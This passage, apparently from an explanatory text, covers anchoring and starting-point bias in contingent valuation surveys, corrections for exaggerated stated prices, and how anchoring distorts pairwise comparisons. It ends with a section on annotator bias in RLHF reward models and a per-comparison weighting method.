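Φ((34.29 − μ)/σ) − Φ((20 − μ)/σ),

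where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The observer adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for everyone in the survey and chooses the μ, σ and w that make the total as large as possible.

Suppose the true mean is £20 and the standard deviation is £10. With w = 0.3, only 7.7% of people say yes to both £20 and £30, compared with 16% if there were no anchoring. An observer who ignores anchoring would conclude that the standard deviation is £7. The observer would still get the mean right in this example, and Herriges and Shogren found the same pattern in their simulations. Alberini and colleagues point out that the mean came out right in those simulations because the values were spread symmetrically and the first amounts averaged about the same as the values. If a survey's first amounts are too high or too low, the estimated mean can be wrong as well.

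The correction works only if different people see different first amounts. If everyone starts at £20, a standard deviation of £10 with w = 0.3 predicts exactly the same answers as a standard deviation of £7 with no anchoring, so a larger sample would not help. Starting some people at £30 separates the two explanations, because 16% would accept £30 if the standard deviation is £10, compared with 7.7% if it is £7. The model assumes that anchoring does not affect these first answers, so they reveal the true spread of values, and the follow-up answers then reveal w.

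*A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up* (Lechner, Rozan and Laisney, 2003) assumes instead that the first amount changes a person's valuation before the first answer. As shown earlier, anchoring under the linear model does not by itself change a yes-or-no answer. If people also make random errors, however, anchoring makes those errors more likely to change the answer, because it moves valuations closer to £20, where a small error can turn a yes into a no.

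### Estimates and rival explanations

Herriges and Shogren applied their model to a survey in north-central Iowa. Burone and Leitner report that the estimated weight was 0.36 for recreational visitors, but that there was no evidence of anchoring among local residents. Later estimates were higher. Whitehead estimated 0.54 in 2002, and Lechner and colleagues estimated 0.63 in a study of air quality in Strasbourg. *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation* (Chien, Huang and Shaw, 2005) estimated 0.65 in a study of air quality in Taiwan, and found that ignoring the bias led to a serious underestimate of what people would pay.

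If the weight is 0.65, there is little reason to ask the second question, because a yes to £20 and a no to £30 would only place a person's value between £20 and £48.57. *Controlling Starting-Point Bias in Double-Bounded Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Flachaire and Hollard, 2006) notes that in earlier research, correcting for the bias removed all the precision that the second question had added, and proposes a method that avoids this loss. *Heterogeneous anchoring in dichotomous choice valuation framework* (Flachaire, Hollard and Luchini, 2007) also finds that the second question can be worth asking once the model allows people to differ in how strongly they anchor.

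All these estimates attribute a particular kind of inconsistency to anchoring, but the second question may change people's answers for other reasons. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* reports that the values behind the two answers are highly correlated but definitely not identical. Someone who has agreed to pay £20 may take a new price of £30 as a sign of government waste or start to bargain, while someone who has refused £20 may suspect that £10 would buy only a smaller clean-up.

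After people say yes, suspecting waste and anchoring both make them more likely to refuse the higher amount. After they say no, anchoring on £20 makes them more willing to pay £10, whereas suspecting a smaller clean-up makes them less willing. In a survey about the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which Alberini and colleagues discuss, the second question lowered the median valuation overall, which fits suspicion better than anchoring. However, *Heterogeneous anchoring and the shift effect in iterative valuation questions* shows that a model that assumes everyone anchors equally can produce a false shift of this kind.

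A wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution can also look like anchoring. In the river example, the sign of anchoring is that fewer people accept £30 in the second question than the bell curve predicts. The same thing would happen if nobody anchored but very high values were rarer than the bell curve implies. Alberini and colleagues simulated surveys to evaluate a common test for anchoring, which estimates a separate effect for each set of amounts and checks whether any differ from zero. The test often missed anchoring, and often indicated anchoring when the real problem was the assumed distribution.

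### Asking for a figure afterwards

Burone and Leitner avoided some of these difficulties by randomising the first amount and asking for an exact figure at the end. In March 2023 they surveyed 1,494 people in Spain and kept 1,184 after removing hasty or unusable responses. Each person chose between their current life and a year in perfect health with less money to spend. The first choice cut their spending by 12.5%, 25% or 50%. After a second choice with a larger or smaller cut, people stated the lowest level of spending at which they would accept the healthier life.

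The share of people whose yes-or-no answers implied they would give up more than 25% of their spending rose with the starting amount, from 46% after the lowest to 60% after the middle one and 69% after the highest.

But some people seem to have paid little attention to the amounts. In the low group, 28% refused both 12.5% and 6.25%, and 32% of the high group refused both 50% and 25%, although these cuts were four times as large. A model that treats every such refusal as a considered judgement would be badly wrong about what these people want.

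The exact figures are easier to interpret. Compared with people who started at 25%, those who started at 12.5% offered 6.6 percentage points less of their spending and those who started at 50% offered 9.9 points more. The 12.5% and 50% groups' offers therefore differed by 16.5 points and their anchors by 37.5, which gives a w of 0.44. In Burone and Leitner's own models, the effect of the first amount was between 0.29 and 0.43. High anchors had less effect on people with a university education and on people who could easily imagine the choice.

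Estimating the effect of the second amount is harder, because people who care more about their health are more likely to say yes, and a yes leads to a higher second amount. In a simple regression, almost the whole effect appears to come from the second amount (0.47) and almost none from the first (0.01), even though only the first was random. To get around this, Burone and Leitner used influences on the second amount that should have no direct effect on the final figure, such as whether people answered on a phone or a laptop. In one model the effect of the second amount fell to 0.03, but with a standard error of 0.17, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

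Burone and Leitner doubt that a true value exists, so they do not solve for v. Instead, they calculate what each person would have stated after each of the three starting amounts. They measure well-being as the money a person would have left after paying for perfect health, and they rank one person as better off than another only if the ranking holds for all three amounts. Bernheim and Rangel similarly rank one option above another only when choices agree under every ancillary condition.

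By this standard, between 6% and 9% of all pairs of people could not be ranked, depending on how the researchers calculated the missing figures. Most pairs were easy to rank because one person had much more money. Among people with similar spending, up to 34% of pairs could not be ranked. Anchoring may therefore do little harm to comparisons between rich and poor people, but it can make it impossible to say which of two people with similar spending is worse off.

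Burone and Leitner advise researchers to start near the expected median and to ask for an exact figure after the yes-or-no questions. Starting near the median limits the average error but still pulls unusually high and low values towards the middle.

### Correcting the direct question

One way to measure demand for an ordinary product is to ask people what they would pay for it. This was the most popular method in a survey of 82 pricing managers in Switzerland, but people tend to exaggerate when no real money is involved. Hofstetter and colleagues tried to remove the exaggeration by combining two cheap questions, each with a different bias.

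They assume that the price someone states in answer to a direct question is v + α + ε. Here α is the average exaggeration for the product and ε is a personal error that averages zero. A separate group answers one yes-or-no question about a random price, which the researchers model as described earlier, with anchoring weights that average zero. The average value is then

average v = (average from the yes-or-no group) + cov(w, v),

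where the covariance is positive if people with higher values tend to have higher weights. Subtracting the average v from the average direct answer gives α, which the researchers then subtract from everyone's stated price.

They tested three versions of this correction in a study of how 826 students valued a gym bag. The basic version sets the covariance to zero, the second adds simulated personal errors, and the full version also includes the covariance. A third group provided a benchmark by stating prices under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with real purchases. The last column compares the profit a seller would expect from the best price according to each set of answers. Prices are in Swiss francs.

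| Method | Average price | Expected profit compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 16.05 | 38% too high |
| Yes-or-no question | 10.95 | 10% too low |
| Direct, basic correction | 11.07 | 22% too low |
| Direct, with simulated errors | 12.09 | 17% too low |
| Direct, full correction | 13.85 | 6% too low |
| Benchmark with real purchases | 13.04 | – |

The basic correction subtracts about 5 francs from each price, when it should subtract 3. The full correction does much better, but Hofstetter and colleagues calculated its covariance as the benchmark average minus the yes-or-no average. They therefore judged the correction against the same benchmark they had used to calculate it. They suggest that in practice a small number of real purchases would be enough to estimate the covariance. This is plausible, because estimating an average takes less data than estimating a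 whole demand curve.

However, a seller could not use the covariance from another product. It was 2.08 francs for the gym bag and −3.20 for a sweatshirt that the researchers tested in the same way. A change of sign between two items of university merchandise suggests that the term includes the effect of every difference between the question formats, not only the link between weights and values. The simulated errors are also questionable, because removing people's real errors would narrow the spread of prices, while adding independent random numbers widens it.

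The method mainly corrects exaggeration. If all the students had just seen an advertisement for a 50-franc bag, the advertisement could have raised both the benchmark prices and the direct answers. The corrected prices would then match a benchmark that was itself anchored.

### What anchors do to comparisons

Comparisons avoid the need to name a price, but they do not necessarily avoid anchoring. Suppose Maya chooses between two books by comparing her anchored valuations of them. If she has just seen one number, a, it affects both books equally and drops out of the difference:

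y₂ − y₁ = (1 − w)(v₂ − v₁).

Say the first book is worth £2 to her, the second £3, and w = 0.3. After an anchor of £10, she values them at £4.40 and £5.10. She still values the second book more, but by 70p instead of £1. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1 per pound, she picks it 67% of the time instead of 73%.

An observer cannot distinguish her choices from those of a less careful chooser with β = 0.7 and no anchoring. An observer who assumes β = 1 would infer that the better book is worth 70p more to her, when the difference is really £1. This mistake is harmless if the observer only needs to know which book she prefers, but an assistant making it would buy the cheaper book when the better one costs an extra 80p.

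Separate anchors are more damaging. Suppose Maya sees £10 next to the £2 book and £0 next to the £3 book. Her valuations become £4.40 and £2.10, so the order reverses and she picks the worse book 91% of the time. In general, the order reverses when the gap between the anchors is more than (1 − w)/w times the gap between the values. With w = 0.3, a gap of £2.33 between the anchors cancels a £1 difference in value.

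When price tags are assigned at random, an observer who ignores them can still infer which book a buyer prefers, but may misjudge the size of the preference. If each book is equally likely to carry the £10 tag, Maya picks the better book 98% of the time when it has the tag and 9% of the time when the other book does, or 53% of the time overall. The observer would correctly conclude that she prefers the better book, but would estimate the difference in value at 13p.

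These calculations assume that anchors change the valuations that people use to choose, so they would not apply under scale distortion.

### Biased comparisons in language model training

Developers of language models collect comparisons in large numbers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns to give each response a score, r. Training adjusts the scores to reduce

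−log [1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_chosen − r_rejected)))],

which is the Boltzmann likelihood from earlier, written as a penalty. The language model then practises producing responses that earn high scores. If annotators make systematic errors, the reward model learns those errors as if they were preferences.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Horter, Markham and colleagues, gives a medical example of anchoring. A patient's chart mentions asthma, and a doctor who fixes on that diagnosis gives too little weight to signs of heart failure. When comparing two written assessments, this doctor may prefer the one that mentions only asthma. The paper cites D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design, for the general point that anchoring and framing shape the preferences annotators express.

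Their remedy is to give each comparison its own β. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(τ − D))).

The threshold τ sets where β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment τ was 0.4 and k was 30, so the formula works almost like a switch. A choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002. When β is that low, the likelihood is about one half whatever the scores are, so the comparison has almost no influence.

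Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and an answer typical of the bias. Instead of using human annotators, they simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and used another version of the same model as the judge.

| Training | Correct answers |
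|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Simulated comparisons, fixed or random β | About 1.7% |
| Simulated comparisons, β set by the judge | 67.6% |

No fixed β would have made the training favor the correct answer. With three votes for the biased answer and one for the correct one, the best-fitting scores put the biased answer ahead by (log 3)/β. Changing β changes the size of this lead but never reverses it. The language model then learns to give the higher-scoring answer, so annotators who were wrong 75% of the time produced a model that was wrong about 98% of the time.

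A separate β for each comparison can reverse the order. If the reward model scored every question independently, the correct answer would score higher exactly when the β of the correct vote was more than three times the β of each biased vote. This explains another of the paper's results, from a smaller set of 205 questions. When β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, accuracy was 9.4%, no better than the 9.9% for a fixed β, because lowering β equally for correct and biased votes leaves the majority unchanged. When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy rose to 54.6%.

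The method therefore relies on the judge recognising a biased answer. In the main experiment, the judge identified the more biased answer 82% of the time. Compared with a fixed β, the method's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers also helped the judge by giving it 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversing its verdicts on any bias where it tended to be wrong.

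Those labels introduce the normative assumption. This assumption is uncontroversial when a question has a correct answer in probability or logic. A comparison between two wines has no such answer, so a judge that labeled one choice biased would need some other basis for inferring what the annotator really prefers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-established experiments show that people are less rational.

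### Discarding an answer or correcting it

Lowering β discards a suspect answer, while the starting-point correction keeps it and allows for the direction of the error. The same correction is possible for comparisons. If book A and book B have anchors a_A and a_B, the log-odds that Maya picks A are

β[(1 − w)(v_A − v_B) + w(a_A − a_B)].

The second term is the effect of the anchors. It equals 3 when £10 appears next to A, £0 appears next to B, w = 0.3 and β = 1. Suppose the observer wants to know whether B is worth £1 more or £1 less than A.

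| Maya's choice | Probability if B is worth £1 more | Probability if B is worth £1 less | Effect on the odds that B is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.9% | 97.6% | Multiplied by 0.93 |
| B | 9.1% | 2.4% | Multiplied by 3.8 |

The corrected model gives little weight to a choice of A, because the anchor would have produced it in either case, and a lot of weight to a choice of B, which Maya made despite the anchor. A β that depends on the chosen answer has a similar effect, but it can mislead when the answer that the bias favours is also the better one. If A is worth £1 more, Maya still picks B about once in 41 choices. An observer who discards every choice of A as biased would be left with only the choices of B and conclude that B is better. This could not happen in Horter and colleagues' data, where the biased answer was always wrong.

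If β is set after seeing the answer, the formula also no longer describes a planner. Suppose β is 0 when the annotator chooses A and 1 when the annotator chooses B. Then A has probability one half and B has a probability that depends on the scores, so the two add up to 1 only when the scores are equal. The method is a rule for weighting data, and its success depends on the judge's accuracy rather than on a theory of how annotators choose.

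Correcting for the direction of the bias is also risky, because the observer needs to know the anchors and estimate w well. Suppose Maya knew the numbers were random and ignored them. She would pick B, the £3 book, 73% of the time. An observer who still assumed w = 0.3 would think she had chosen B despite a strong push towards A, and would infer that B was worth £5.71 more to her than A, when the true difference was £1. Discarding her choices of A would also exaggerate her preference. An observer who gave all her choices a lower β would at least rank the books correctly, without assuming a direction for the bias.

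An experimenter can reduce this risk by swapping the anchors and recording the two sets of choices separately. In the example with w = 0.3, the log-odds of choosing B are −2.3 when the £10 is next to A and 3.7 when it is next to B. Their average is 0.7, which is the difference in value after shrinking by 1 − w. Half the gap between them is 3, which is the effect of the anchors. If Maya had ignored the numbers, both log-odds would have been 1 and the gap would have been zero. The pooled figure of 53% doesn't separate the two effects, so the record has to show which number each person saw next to which option.
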